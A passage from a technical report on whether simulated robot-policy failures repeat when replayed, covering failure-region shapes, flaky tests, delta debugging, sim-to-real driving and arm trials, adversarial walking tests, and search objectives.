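Small errors in pose, friction or timing change the outcome only near the failure boundary, and some policies fail far from it. Suppose a robot reaches for the spot where a bottle stood during training, but the bottle is now 25 cm away. An error of a few millimetres will not make the grasp succeed, so the robot will miss in every replay. If most robot failures were like this, closeness to the boundary would explain very few of the failures that do not repeat.

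### Point, strip and block patterns

Software testers describe the same contrast by the shape of the set of failing inputs. Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, illustrate three patterns with small faulty programs that take two whole numbers, X and Y:

- In a block pattern, the failing inputs fill a compact area. One program should return 2X when both numbers are between 0 and 10, but it returns X, so all 81 such inputs fail.
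- In a strip pattern, they form a long, narrow band. Another program changes its formula at Y = 0 instead of Y = 1, so it fails at Y = 1 for every value of X.
- In a point pattern, they are isolated. The last program subtracts Y instead of adding it when both numbers are multiples of 4, so the inputs next to a failing one all succeed.

A software tester can normally repeat a failure by rerunning the program with exactly the same input, however the failing inputs are distributed, but their distribution affects how easily failures are found. Neighbouring inputs tend to have the same outcome, so adaptive random testing places each new test far from those that have already passed. In experiments with 12 programs containing planted errors, it needed up to 50% fewer tests than purely random testing.

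A robot's replay differs slightly from the specified input, so whether a failure repeats also depends on how the failures are arranged. A failure at an isolated point almost never repeats. If the failures form a strip, only errors across its width affect whether they repeat. For example, if a plug fails when it is misaligned by 3.0 to 3.5 mm, at any friction, the engineer has to control the misalignment to reproduce the failure but can ignore the friction.

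Failures well inside a block are likely to repeat when replayed, but a smaller share of the block's failures repeats when there are more conditions. Suppose a block is 20 replay errors wide in each condition and the failures are spread evenly within it. On average, 92% of them repeat with two conditions, but only 72% repeat with eight, because more of the block's volume lies near at least one side when there are eight.

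The review cites several studies in which failing inputs mostly formed contiguous regions, often with sharp edges. The researchers who defined the patterns expected blocks and strips to be more common than points. All of this concerns conventional programs, so it is only an analogy for robots.

### Heavy objects in simulation

Kim's pick-and-place simulations offer more direct evidence. Kim ran a scripted controller 20,000 times, spreading the runs evenly over the permitted conditions. Half the runs used a Franka Panda arm, which squeezes objects between two fingers, and half used a UR5e, which lifts them by suction. The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of its runs and the UR5e in 74.3%, so failures were common with both arms.

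The four danger zones, where both arms succeeded less than 40% of the time, are neighbouring ranges of mass that form a single zone from 0.935 to 2.114 kg. The Franka's success rate fell from 21% to 7% across this zone, while the UR5e's stayed between 25% and 31%. A 1.5 kg object is more than 500 g from either edge, so a small error in measuring its mass would not place it outside the zone.

However, each of these success rates averages over all the other conditions. Since some runs in the zone succeeded, a run with a heavy object may fail only because the friction is also slightly too low. That failure would be far from the boundary in mass but close to it in friction. The two arms also may not share a weakness, since the UR5e's failures were all missed grasps, while the Franka also dropped objects, hit obstacles and ran out of time.

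The friction–mass boundary that Kim fitted to the Franka runs is gradual. For a half-kilogram object, the fitted chance of success rises from 18% to 87% over the whole range of friction coefficients tested, 0.05 to 1.2. A friction error of 0.024, the standard deviation measured across a sheet of plywood, changes that chance by less than two percentage points. If single scenarios behaved like this, replay error would hardly matter.

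The fit does not show that they do. It leaves out six conditions, and averaging over them can make a sharp boundary look gradual, as with the planned mug grasps. The boundary's position is also uncertain. For a one-kilogram object, Kim's text puts it at a friction of 0.62, but the formula gives 0.82.

A larger model that uses all eight conditions assigns a higher risk to a failed run than to a successful one 78% of the time (an AUC of 0.780). The AUC would be 1 if the boundary were sharp and the model placed it correctly. Kim attributes part of the shortfall to differences in starting state, physics calculation and controller timing between runs of the same scenario, and estimates that even a perfectly calibrated model would reach only 0.85 to 0.90. The rest presumably comes from the model's simple form, which cannot represent a strongly curved boundary.

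Kim also ran 10,000 more Franka simulations to map the transition between success and failure. For each continuous condition separately, Kim divided the range into ten bins, found the bins with a success rate of 30% to 70%, and sampled only from the range those bins spanned. Of these runs, 30% used slippery, heavier objects, and every scene contained at least one obstacle. The robot succeeded in 63.9% of the runs.

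Adding these runs makes uncertain outcomes look more common than they are across the full range. It also makes the rise in AUC from 0.754 to 0.780 hard to interpret, because the two figures come from different mixtures of easy and hard scenarios. Even the evenly spread runs do not show how often the robot would fail in use, since a factory that handles only light parts, for example, would never enter the heavy zone.

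### Moved objects and mirrors

Learned policies can fail over much larger regions when something differs from their training. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved objects in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. Two policies, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded once the object was more than about 0.2 length units from its usual place. A stronger one, π0.5, never succeeded beyond about 0.4 units. The arm often went to the object's old position, and in one test it closed its gripper there even after the researchers had removed the object.

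This failure region is broad but has a fairly sharp edge. A search for the smallest displacement that makes OpenVLA fail would still return one just past 0.2 units. Search can therefore return failures close to the boundary even when the failure region is broad. A broad region also contains failures farther from the boundary, so the engineer could replay one at 0.3 units instead.

The size of such a region depends on the policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved a bowl, a box of cream cheese and a wine bottle to six new places each. Three policies that succeed in 87% to 98% of runs on the original tasks failed every time, even when the object had moved less than 20 cm. Another policy, π0.5, succeeded in 47.5% of runs with moves below 20 cm, 57.5% at 20 to 30 cm, and 6% beyond that. Strengthening the influence of π0.5's visual input and weakening the direct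 influence of the instruction raised its success rate for moves below 20 cm to 85% without retraining.

These results come from simulation, but a mirror caused a similarly large drop in success on a real robot. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two policies on a Franka arm with no mirror, with an upright mirror beside the workspace, and with a mirrored tabletop. They took the idea of using mirrors from a test of self-recognition in animals and did not need an optimizer to find it. Over four tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 77.5% without a mirror to 52.5% with the upright mirror and 27.5% with the mirrored tabletop. FastWAM's fell from 60% to 30% and 10%.

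With the mirrored tabletop, both policies' success rate at stacking blocks fell from 80% to zero. Each figure comes from ten trials, two in each of five object layouts. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, but a drop from 80% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Since both policies failed in every layout, moving a block by a few millimetres would probably not help. How broad the failure is depends on the task, though, because π0.5 still placed fruit and vegetables correctly in 60% of trials.

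Simulated trials with other policies suggest how failures can fill broad regions of conditions. In three tasks on a mirrored tabletop, a policy called VPP2 closed its gripper on nothing and lifted the empty gripper in 95.6% of runs. It never did this without the mirror.

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the simulations with plain panels of the same shape. Their counts imply that a policy called WALL-OSS succeeded in 81 of 120 runs with nothing added, 41 with two plain panels and 18 with two mirrors. The panels therefore reduced successes more than the reflections did. The mirrored tabletop changes only the surface finish, so it adds no obstacle. The simulated and real trials used different policies, so they do not show how often a particular simulated failure repeats on a real robot.

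### How steeply success falls between neighbouring conditions

At the edge of a broad failure region, replay error matters only if the success rate changes steeply. For *WorldFailBench*, Zhang and colleagues changed an object's position, orientation or size in steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. In each of two simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, they selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points.

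Chance alone can produce such pairs. If a policy succeeded half the time at both conditions, the results of ten runs at each would differ by that much 26% of the time. To check, Zhang and colleagues ran two new batches on the pairs they had already chosen. Most of the gaps are real, since the same condition did worse in both batches for 95% to 100% of the RoboTwin pairs and 85% to 95% of the LIBERO pairs, depending on what the researchers had changed.

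In RoboTwin, for example, the success rate fell from 100% to 0% when a cup's displacement increased from 20 to 24 cm, and also when a roller shrank from 0.6 to 0.4 times its original size. Success rates in LIBERO typically change less. The benchmark mainly tests AI models that predict such changes by generating video, and two of these models never predicted the right direction for a change of position in LIBERO. They predicted either no change or a change in the wrong direction, so each error was at least as large as the true change. Their errors averaged 53 percentage points, so the true changes for position average at most 53 points.

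The gap sizes in the two batches are also unusually close, differing by an average of 3.5 points for positions in LIBERO. At a true success rate of 70%, two independent batches of ten runs would differ by about 16 points on average. The repeated runs may therefore have shared some randomness, which would make the outcomes look more predictable than they are.

The steps are also too large to show how replay error affects the outcome. Each 4 cm step is 80 times the plug's replay error of 0.5 mm. If the success rate fell evenly over those 4 cm, a 0.5 mm error would change it by about one percentage point, but if it fell within a tenth of a millimetre, the same error could reverse the outcome. An engineer could find out by halving the interval six times, to about 0.6 mm.

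Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs for their large gaps, so the pairs cannot show how common steep changes are. They also do not show how far the failure region continues beyond the worse condition.

### When to expect broad regions and when thin ones

Broad failure regions are most likely where a policy is weak or where conditions differ from its training. The policies that reached for an object's old position could not reliably act on its new one, so moving the object slightly did not help. A policy that handles its training conditions well is less likely to fail across broad regions of them. Its remaining failures tend to come from unusually large errors or unlucky combinations, and if these follow a normal distribution, the limit on the depth of rare failures applies.

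Testing and retraining strengthen this pattern, because broad regions are easier to find. If a region covers 5% of the tested conditions, 59 random runs have a 95% chance of hitting it. A strip that covers 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs for the same chance. Developers who retrain on the failures they find therefore tend to remove the broad regions first.

This works only for conditions that somebody varies. Liu and colleagues point out that existing robustness tests change the lighting, background and camera angle but not the reflections. A policy can pass all of them and still fail whenever the table is shiny. A search in simulation cannot find this failure either if the simulator's scenarios do not include the table's finish, and Kim's eight conditions do not include it. Failures found by search may therefore lie closer to the boundary than robot failures in general, partly because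 the broad ones depend on conditions outside the search.

### Rare triggers

A failure can be rare because its trigger is rare, yet occur across a wide range of conditions once the trigger is present. Suppose one workstation in 500 has a mirrored tabletop, and the policy can never stack blocks there. Mirror failures make up 0.2% of all stacking attempts, close to the plug's 0.27% failure rate. But the stacking failure happens in every layout on the mirrored table, while the plug fails when an ordinary misalignment is large, usually just past the boundary.

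The failure rate combines two probabilities:

P(failure due to the trigger) = P(trigger) × P(failure, given the trigger)

The limit on depth does not apply to the mirrored table or the new type of connector. An engineer who reports only the product of the two factors loses the information she needs for a replay. She should estimate the first factor from workplace records and the second from runs with the trigger present.

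The replay also has to include the trigger. If she repeats the failed layout on an ordinary table, the policy stacks the blocks 80% of the time, and the failure seems to have disappeared. This can easily happen when the log records the blocks' positions but not the table's surface. The failure would look just like one near the boundary, although it disappeared because the replay left out a condition, not because a recorded condition was slightly wrong.

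A search for the most likely failure would probably miss the failures on mirrored tables too. The policy fails in 20% of attempts on ordinary tables, so those failures are about 100 times as common. To find the mirror failures, the engineer would have to run a separate search with a mirrored table in place.

### Sampling around a found failure

The engineer can also tell a broad region from a thin one by repeating the simulated reruns that estimate a failure's repeat probability, this time with changes larger than the replay error. The share of runs that fail at each size of change indicates the region's shape. The table shows the expected shares for the plug, where size is the standard deviation of the change in misalignment.

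| Failure found | Exact rerun | 0.5 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just past the boundary, at 3.1 mm | 100% | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| Deep in a broad region, at 7 mm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Centre of a strip 0.5 mm wide | 100% | 38% | 20% | 10% |
| Policy that fails at random in 27% of runs everywhere | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

The exact reruns distinguish a random policy from a thin failure region, either of which could produce a failure share of 27%. If the policy is random, the engineer needs a few dozen exact reruns.

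A few runs are enough to recognize a broad region. If eight reruns with changes of 1 mm all fail, the failure is almost certainly not at 3.1 mm, because all eight reruns of a failure there would fail only 0.7% of the time. Twenty runs at each of the four sizes, 80 in total, would take a little over two minutes at the average speed of Kim's simulations.

When a scenario has many conditions, the engineer should again scale each change by that condition's replay error. Reruns are then more likely to succeed because the changes add up. If many do, she can vary one condition at a time to find which ones matter. The robot might keep failing with the heavy object at any mass between 1 and 2 kg but succeed after a slight increase in friction. On hardware, she would then need to control the friction carefully but could choose almost any mass in that range. She still needs the joint test, because varying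 one condition at a time can miss failures that disappear only when two conditions change together.

Some simulator faults, such as the one that threw the can out of its basket, would also look like broad failures in these reruns. Kim reports a more extreme case, in which the policy GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65% of runs on LIBERO tasks in the simulator MuJoCo but in none of 68 scenarios in the simulator Isaac Sim, even with ordinary lighting and centred objects. The scripted controller completed all 68. Kim attributes the difference to the images, the contact physics and the objects. Slight changes to the pose or friction in any of those 68 scenarios would probably have produced only more failures, but those failures would not show that the policy fails on a real robot.

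## What repeated runs in simulators and on hardware show

A failure can disappear on replay because the scenario is close to the boundary or because the original failure was bad luck. If the policy or the simulator varies from run to run, the policy can fail once during a search in a scenario it nearly always handles, then succeed in every replay.

### Failures that were bad luck

Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 scenarios once each. In 990 of them the policy fails 2% of the time, and in the other 10 it fails 90% of the time. She will record about 29 failures, roughly 20 from the large group and 9 from the small one. If she reruns those 29 scenarios under identical conditions, about 30% of them (8 or 9) will fail again. The other 70% will succeed, even though the simulator is perfect and the replay error is zero.

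In general, if p is a scenario's failure probability, the share of randomly found failures that repeat in an exact rerun is

repeat share = average of p² / average of p.

In the example, p averages 2.9%. The repeat share could then range from 2.9%, if all scenarios had the same failure probability, to 100%, if each scenario either always failed or never did. The overall failure rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many failures will repeat.

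Bad luck can also explain results that closeness to the boundary cannot. In an earlier example, only 3 of 20 failures repeated. If all 20 lay on a flat boundary, 3 or fewer would repeat about 0.1% of the time. With the mixture of scenarios above, that would happen about 12% of the time.

If the engineer reruns the 29 failures once in simulation and keeps only those that fail again, 86% of the ones she keeps will fail a third time. This remedy takes only 29 runs beyond the first 1,000.

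Severity scores have the same problem. Suppose an optimizer runs 1,000 scenarios once each, and all have the same average clearance, with a standard deviation of 1 cm between runs. The lowest clearance will be about 3.2 cm below the average, but a rerun of that scenario will on average show no shortfall. A failure with a wide margin can therefore also be due to chance, unless the optimizer averages several runs of each scenario.

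Retraining on such failures can look more successful than it is. If the engineer retrained the policy on her 29 failures and then tested it on them again, about 20 would succeed even if the training had changed nothing. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, use one AI model to propose scene changes that break a robot program written by another. The proposing model scores

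(1 − s₀) × max(0, s₁ − s₀),

where s₀ is the program's success rate on the changed scene before revision and s₁ is the rate two rounds later. If each rate came from a single run, a scene that failed by bad luck and later succeeded would earn the full score of 1 without any improvement in the program. Running each scene more often reduces this effect.

### How much identical runs differ

Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails under the same conditions. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites work on driving simulators by Amini and others, in which up to 74% of the generated tests were flaky in some configurations. Rerunning the tests could also change how many failures a search appeared to find.

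Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing*, cite a second study, which found that about a third of the scenarios run in the driving simulator CARLA were potentially flaky. The causes of the flakiness included software bugs and the rendering engine. In their own experiments, they reran automatically generated tests of 36 web services 100 times and found flaky tests for 31 of the services, even though web services involve no physics.

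Variation between repeated runs can come from outside the simulator. Fremont and colleagues simulated the conditions of four test-track runs of a self-driving car, five times each. Between two simulations of the same run, the car's paths differed by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 metres or seconds at the point where they differed most. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues suggest that tests whose simulated runs vary little are more likely to be reproducible on the track.

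Manipulation policies can also vary between runs. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran each policy three times from the same 2,000 starting positions in LIBERO. The original policy failed in 1.87% of its 6,000 runs, or about 112. It could have failed once from each of 112 starting positions, or all three times from about 37. An engineer could expect few of the failures to repeat in the first case and almost all of them in the second.

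Valle and colleagues measured how often particular failures repeat from a fixed start. They tested GR00T N1.7, a policy that turns random noise into actions, on three long tasks in LIBERO. They restarted the policy from a point late in a failed run, with the same scene and instruction each time. It failed again in about 97% of runs when putting two objects in a basket, 99% when putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, and about 75% when turning on a stove and placing a pot on it. About one replay in four of the stove task would therefore succeed even if a laboratory reproduced the scene perfectly.

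### Cutting a failing test to fewer events

The late starts came from delta debugging, a method for shortening a failing test. It removes part of the test, runs what is left, and keeps the shorter version if that still fails. Otherwise it puts some of the removed part back and runs the test again.

Valle and colleagues illustrate this with a small wheeled robot that leaves its lane at the 17th of 20 points along a route. The program first drops the points after the 17th. It then starts the robot at the 9th point, and later at the 13th, and the robot leaves its lane both times. When the robot starts at the 15th point, it stays in its lane, so the program goes back to the 14th, and the robot leaves its lane again. An engineer now has four points to examine instead of 20.

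When a test is flaky, one run cannot show whether shortening it has removed the cause of the failure. Valle and colleagues therefore run a shortened test 30 times before finally accepting it. They group the failures by type, check that the intended type still occurs often enough, and compare details such as where the robot left its lane.

The method was applied to the wheeled robot, GR00T N1.7 and software that assigns lifts to passengers in a building. Each lift test covered a whole day and 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The shortened lift tests took 83% to 96% less time to reach the failure and reproduced it in 95% to 100% of runs. The wheeled robot's tests became 60% to 84% shorter and reproduced the failure in 93% to 100% of runs.

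In all three systems, the shortened tests failed more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that random variation can change the course of a run at every step, so runs with fewer steps vary less. They did not test this explanation separately, and at least two other effects could contribute.

Starting a test partway through a task can turn a rare event into a starting condition. Suppose a gripper slips in 5% of runs, and the plug insertion fails 95% of the time after a slip but always succeeds otherwise. The full test fails in just under 5% of runs, while a test that starts right after the slip fails in 95%. The later start is much better for finding out why the insertion fails after a slip, but the higher failure rate doesn't mean the robot is more likely to fail in use.

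The acceptance rule also favours tests that fail often. It rejects a shortened test that fails much less often than the original, but it sets no upper limit on the failure rate. If the original failed in 15 of 30 runs, the program could accept a version that fails in 12 and would not reject one for failing in all 30. Random differences between candidates therefore tend to raise the failure rate.

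The time limit may also matter for GR00T N1.7. The shortened tests kept 50 of the original 720 actions, the fewest the program allowed. A robot that has not yet picked up the pot is unlikely to finish the task in 50 actions, whatever went wrong earlier.

Using fewer runs per check can let unreliable tests pass. On one of the wheeled robot's three circuits, tests accepted after 10 runs reproduced the failure only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for tests accepted after 30. More runs did not always help, however, and they took longer. On another circuit, the average time to shorten a test rose from about 2 hours with 10 runs per check to nearly 15 hours with 40.

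Valle and colleagues did all of this in simulation. On hardware, a late start can be harder to reproduce than the original start. An engineer can place a wheeled robot at the 14th point with the right heading, but she can't easily start a walking robot halfway through a step. A late start removes random events, but a larger replay error may cancel that benefit.

### Why fewest events is not the smallest perturbation

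Delta debugging removes events from a failing run until the robot succeeds, but it doesn't change the size of those that remain. It therefore doesn't necessarily push the failure towards the boundary.

Suppose a walking robot falls when any single push exceeds 25 N, and it receives nine pushes of 2 N and one of 40 N. Delta debugging would remove the nine weak pushes but leave the strong one at 40 N, 15 N above the boundary. A search for the smallest perturbation would reduce the strong push to just over 25 N. If the pushes on a real robot varied by 5 N, the 40 N push would cause a fall nearly every time, and the push just over 25 N would cause one about half the time.

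The two methods have more similar effects when many events add up to cause a failure. If a robot falls when the pushes on it total more than 30 N, and a test applies ten pushes of 4 N, delta debugging can remove two of them, leaving a total of 32 N. Removing one more would keep the robot upright. Shortening the test has moved it from 10 N past the boundary to 2 N past it, which makes the failure less likely to recur in a replay.

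Classical delta debugging guarantees that removing any single remaining event makes the failure disappear. The version for flaky tests does not guarantee this, because its decisions depend on random outcomes. The classical guarantee covers only whole events, so it does not limit how far a failure is from the boundary in newtons, millimetres or seconds. The attacker that received a fixed penalty for each time step in which it disturbed the humanoid had a similar objective.

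### Two simulated failures on a test track

Fremont and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of whether simulated failures happen again. They simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. Three numbers described each scenario: how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they hesitate. A run failed if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

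The researchers drew 1,294 scenarios at random, and 2% failed. To replay with a real car and a pedestrian dummy, they chose two failures from the main cluster and five scenarios that had been safe in simulation. Three of those five were close to failures, and the other two had only safe neighbours.

| Scenario | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Track runs that failed |
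|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Second failure | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58 and 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Three marginally safe scenarios | 4.05 to 5.85 m | 1.94 to 14.38 m | 1 of 10 |
| Two clearly safe scenarios | 5.45 and 5.95 m | 2.79 to 9.00 m | 0 of 5 |

The simulation was a useful guide to which scenarios were dangerous. The simulated failures failed again in 5 of 8 runs, including one collision with the dummy, while the scenarios that were safe in simulation stayed safe in 14 of 15. If the simulated result had been unrelated to the outcome of these runs, a split this uneven would have occurred less than 1% of the time, although repeated runs of a few scenarios are not fully independent.

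The results also fit the argument because the two simulated failures missed the limit by only 0.27 m and 0.59 m, while the closest distances on the track varied by much more than that. But these margins measure how severe the failures were, not how small a change in the pedestrian's timing or walking distance would have made the scenario safe.

Part of the replay error came from starting the dummy by hand. The equipment that pulled it could not start automatically, so a person started it when a countdown ended. The dummy moved at 1 metre per second, so starting half a second late left it half a metre behind.

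Some of the mismatch may come from simulator bias. In 17 of the 23 track runs, the car stayed farther from the dummy than it had in simulation. Selecting failures could explain some of this, since scenarios with unusually small distances tend to have larger ones when repeated. It cannot explain why the same happened in 11 of the 15 runs of the safe scenarios, which already had fairly large distances in simulation. The manual start could also have produced such a shift if the operator was consistently early or late.

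The same scenario sometimes failed for different reasons in different runs. The first scenario failed twice on the track, once because the software did not detect the dummy for at least a second and once because it kept switching between yielding and driving on. The second scenario failed three times, once because the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car and twice because of the same switching. An engineer who counts only violations would record five repeats, but fixing the detection problem would prevent only one of them.

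For the resimulations described above, Fremont and colleagues measured when the dummy had actually started and stopped in a track run, then simulated those times instead of the intended ones. This removes most of the replay error from the comparison, so the remaining difference comes mainly from the simulator and the driving software. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not reproduce the effect of a slight uphill slope. They compared the cars' paths but not whether each run was safe, so the effect of replay error on the safety verdicts remains unknown.

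### An attack that can react to the robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues found a failure that appeared at the same level of disturbance in simulation and on hardware. They attacked a walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The policy had been part of a winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The attacker was a second neural network. Fifty times a second, it could change the robot's speed commands and add an error to the robot's estimate of its orientation.

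With orientation errors of up to 3°, the attacker made the robot fall on flat ground in both simulation and reality, but the robot stayed up in both when the errors were capped at 2°. In the hardware trial at 3°, the researchers stopped the robot just before it hit the ground. After they retrained the policy against such attacks, newly trained attackers failed to make the robot fall in either setting with errors of up to 5°.

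If larger caps always make the attack stronger, the boundary for the original policy lies between 2° and 3° both in simulation and on the robot. The failure at 3° is therefore at most 1° past the boundary, and the two boundaries differ by less than 1°. The driving study reports nothing this close to a measured boundary distance. But the paper does not give the number of hardware runs, so it provides no repeat rate.

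The attacker receives the same observations as the walking policy, so it can respond to what the robot is doing. If the real robot puts its foot down 40 ms later than the simulated one, a recorded sequence of disturbances would arrive too early, while a reactive attacker could wait until the foot lands. Since a balance error can grow fivefold in half a second, the mistimed recording could make the rest of the run go quite differently. Shi and colleagues do not state outright whether they ran the attacker live on the hardware or played back a recording. If it ran live, they repeated a strategy for making the robot fall, which is much easier to repeat than one exact scenario.

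Their simulations of a simpler walking policy show how large this advantage can be. Four standard tests with pushes of up to 100 N did not make the robot fall once in 1,000 trials, while a trained attacker limited to the same forces made it fall every time. Shi and colleagues also asked 100 people with a background in robotics to try, using a joystick that controlled the pushes and some of the robot's speed commands. Only three succeeded within five minutes. Failures can therefore be extremely rare under random disturbances and still happen reliably when an attacker times each disturbance to the robot's movements.

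Timing may also explain why errors of 2° were harmless. The robot's own orientation estimate was off by almost 3° at times during an ordinary indoor walk, but it didn't fall, perhaps because those errors were not timed to hit its weak moments. Playing back one recorded attack several times would show how much the result depends on the attacker being able to react. If the argument about replays is right, the recording should make the robot fall less often than the live attacker does, especially when errors are capped just above the level needed for a fall.

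### Paired trials with a low-cost arm

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) provides a larger sample. It tested five policies on moving household objects with a small 3D-printed arm. One policy is a language model that writes code and relies on another of the five for grasping. None had trained on data from the real setup. Each policy attempted the same 45 layouts once in simulation and once on the robot, which gives 225 pairs of runs. To match the layouts, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects onto the overhead camera's view of the real table.

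Depending on the policy, the two outcomes agreed in 56% to 91% of layouts. There were 67 disagreements. In 57 of them the policy succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot, and in 10 it was the other way round. Together with the success rates, these figures give the full breakdown:

| | Failed on the robot | Succeeded on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 89 | 10 |
| Succeeded in simulation | 57 | 69 |

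On the robot, 90% of the simulated failures happened again, a much higher share than on the test track. But the policies failed in 65% of all real trials. Even if the layout had made no difference and each policy had failed on the robot at its own average rate, about 73% of the simulated failures would have been followed by a real one. The simulation therefore did identify difficult layouts, but the 90% figure overstates how well it did this.

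The simulated failure rate was 44%, far above the rates at which failures must lie close to the boundary, so these failures probably fill broad regions. Hickok chose the layouts to cover different tasks and objects, without searching for failures. The result is good evidence that such failures recur when replayed, but it has little bearing on the rare failures of a mature policy.

Two differences between the simulator and the real setup partly explain the 57 failures that the simulation missed. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily knock it out of place, which counts as a failure. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated trials but only 3 of 9 real ones. Hickok had also shrunk some of the larger objects in the simulator to 70–90% of their real size. Both differences make the simulated task easier, which may also help explain why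 so many of the simulated failures repeated.

The match was weaker in an earlier comparison in the same paper, which held fewer conditions constant. Hickok trained one policy on real data and another on simulated data, and compared them on 906 episodes with the same tasks and objects but different object positions. The outcomes agreed in 66% of episodes, compared with about 49% expected by chance given the two success rates. When both policies failed, they failed in the same way, for example by missing the grasp, only 47% of the time.

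In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise matched their simulated and real scenes only approximately and found partial agreement on safety. They score safety separately from success because 6% to 21% of successful simulated runs broke a safety rule, for example by spilling something. A replay can therefore repeat a safety violation even though the robot now completes the task, so whether a failure counts as repeated depends on which requirement the engineer checks.

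### What a direct test would need

The two driving failures repeated in 5 out of 8 track runs, but these results do not show how far the failures were from the boundary. If both were on a flat boundary, the expected repeat rate would be 50%, and 5 or more repeats would occur 36% of the time. If both were one replay error past it, the expected rate would be 84%, and 5 or fewer repeats would occur 12% of the time. Five repeats would not be surprising in either case. Driving software that fails at random in 60% of runs could also produce this result with no replay error.

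An engineer can tell these explanations apart by replaying, on hardware, failures that lie at several known distances from the boundary. She would first estimate each distance in simulation by changing the conditions in small steps and running the simulation several times at each step. The table shows the share of failures that should repeat on hardware. In it, τ is the standard deviation of the replay error.

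| Explanation | At the boundary | τ past it | 2τ past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay error at a flat boundary | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| The same, with the real boundary 2τ further out | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| A policy that fails at random in 30% of runs | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Twenty replays at each distance would usually be enough to distinguish these patterns. Each run on the test track took 10 to 15 minutes, so 60 runs would take 10 to 15 hours, plus the setup, which occupied about eight people for half a day. A robot arm that resets its own scene could do 60 runs overnight. Spreading the replays over several failures at each distance would limit the effect of any one failure that lies at a corner of the failure region or in a thin strip.

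She should also record the actual conditions of every replay. In the first plug example, if the camera measured 2.8 mm, she could count the successful insertion as correctly predicted. If it measured 3.4 mm, the success would be evidence of simulator bias or randomness, provided the camera's error is much smaller than 0.4 mm. She could then run the policy several more times at 3.4 mm in simulation to see whether it sometimes succeeds there too.

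## Search objectives that reward failing with a margin

An engineer who wants failures at known distances past the boundary can change what the search rewards. The search can look for the scenario with the most severe violation, the highest failure rate among slightly altered copies, the widest surrounding zone in which every test fails, or the highest predicted chance of failure. Searches with these four objectives can return quite different scenarios for the same policy.

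### Maximizing severity

Let ρ(x) be the robustness value of the run in scenario x, which is negative if the run violates the requirement. The severity objective is to

maximize −ρ(x).

The program simulates each candidate only once, scores the run and moves towards lower robustness values. It continues after the first failure, unlike the classic search loop.

In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) assume that a lower score means both a more severe failure and more confidence that the test really fails. This assumption is reasonable when the outcome changes gradually. For example, a car that exceeds its speed limit by 20 km/h needs a bigger correction than one that exceeds it by 0.2 km/h.

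When contact is involved, the severity of a failure often doesn't show how far it is from the boundary between success and failure. The plug misses its required depth by 10 mm whether the misalignment is 3.1 mm or 7 mm, so all its failures get the same score, and the score can't guide the search beyond the first one it finds. Kim treats any collision as a violation with zero tolerance and a timeout as degraded performance. A search that followed this ranking would score a run in which the arm just clips an obstacle as a worse failure than a timeout, even if a 1 mm shift would prevent the collision and no small change would prevent the timeout.

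The worst outcome can even lie right at the boundary. The humanoid from the section on boundary distance clears a 20 mm door sill but falls at a 21 mm one. Suppose it recognizes any sill above 25 mm as an obstacle and stops in front of it. Stopping fails the task but does no damage, so a severity search returns a fall between 21 and 25 mm. The search would not return a 40 mm sill, even though the robot would fail its task there in every replay.

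The guarantees for robustness values do not rule this out, because they are based on the recorded motion, and raising the sill by one millimetre can change that motion completely.

### Maximizing the failure rate over perturbed copies

The second objective is to

maximize R(x) = P(the policy fails at x + e),

where e is a random replay error. If the engineer draws e from the errors her laboratory actually makes, R(x) is the repeat probability itself, apart from simulator bias. The program estimates it for each candidate from m simulated copies.

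Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this idea for attacks on image classifiers. An ordinary attack alters an image until the classifier mislabels it, and the effect often disappears when someone photographs a print of that image from a slightly different angle. They instead maximized an average over random transformations t:

average of log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × average visible difference between t(x′) and t(x).

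Here x is the original image or surface pattern, x′ is the altered one, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes visible changes. At each optimization step, the program draws new transformations, such as rotations, lighting changes and camera noise.

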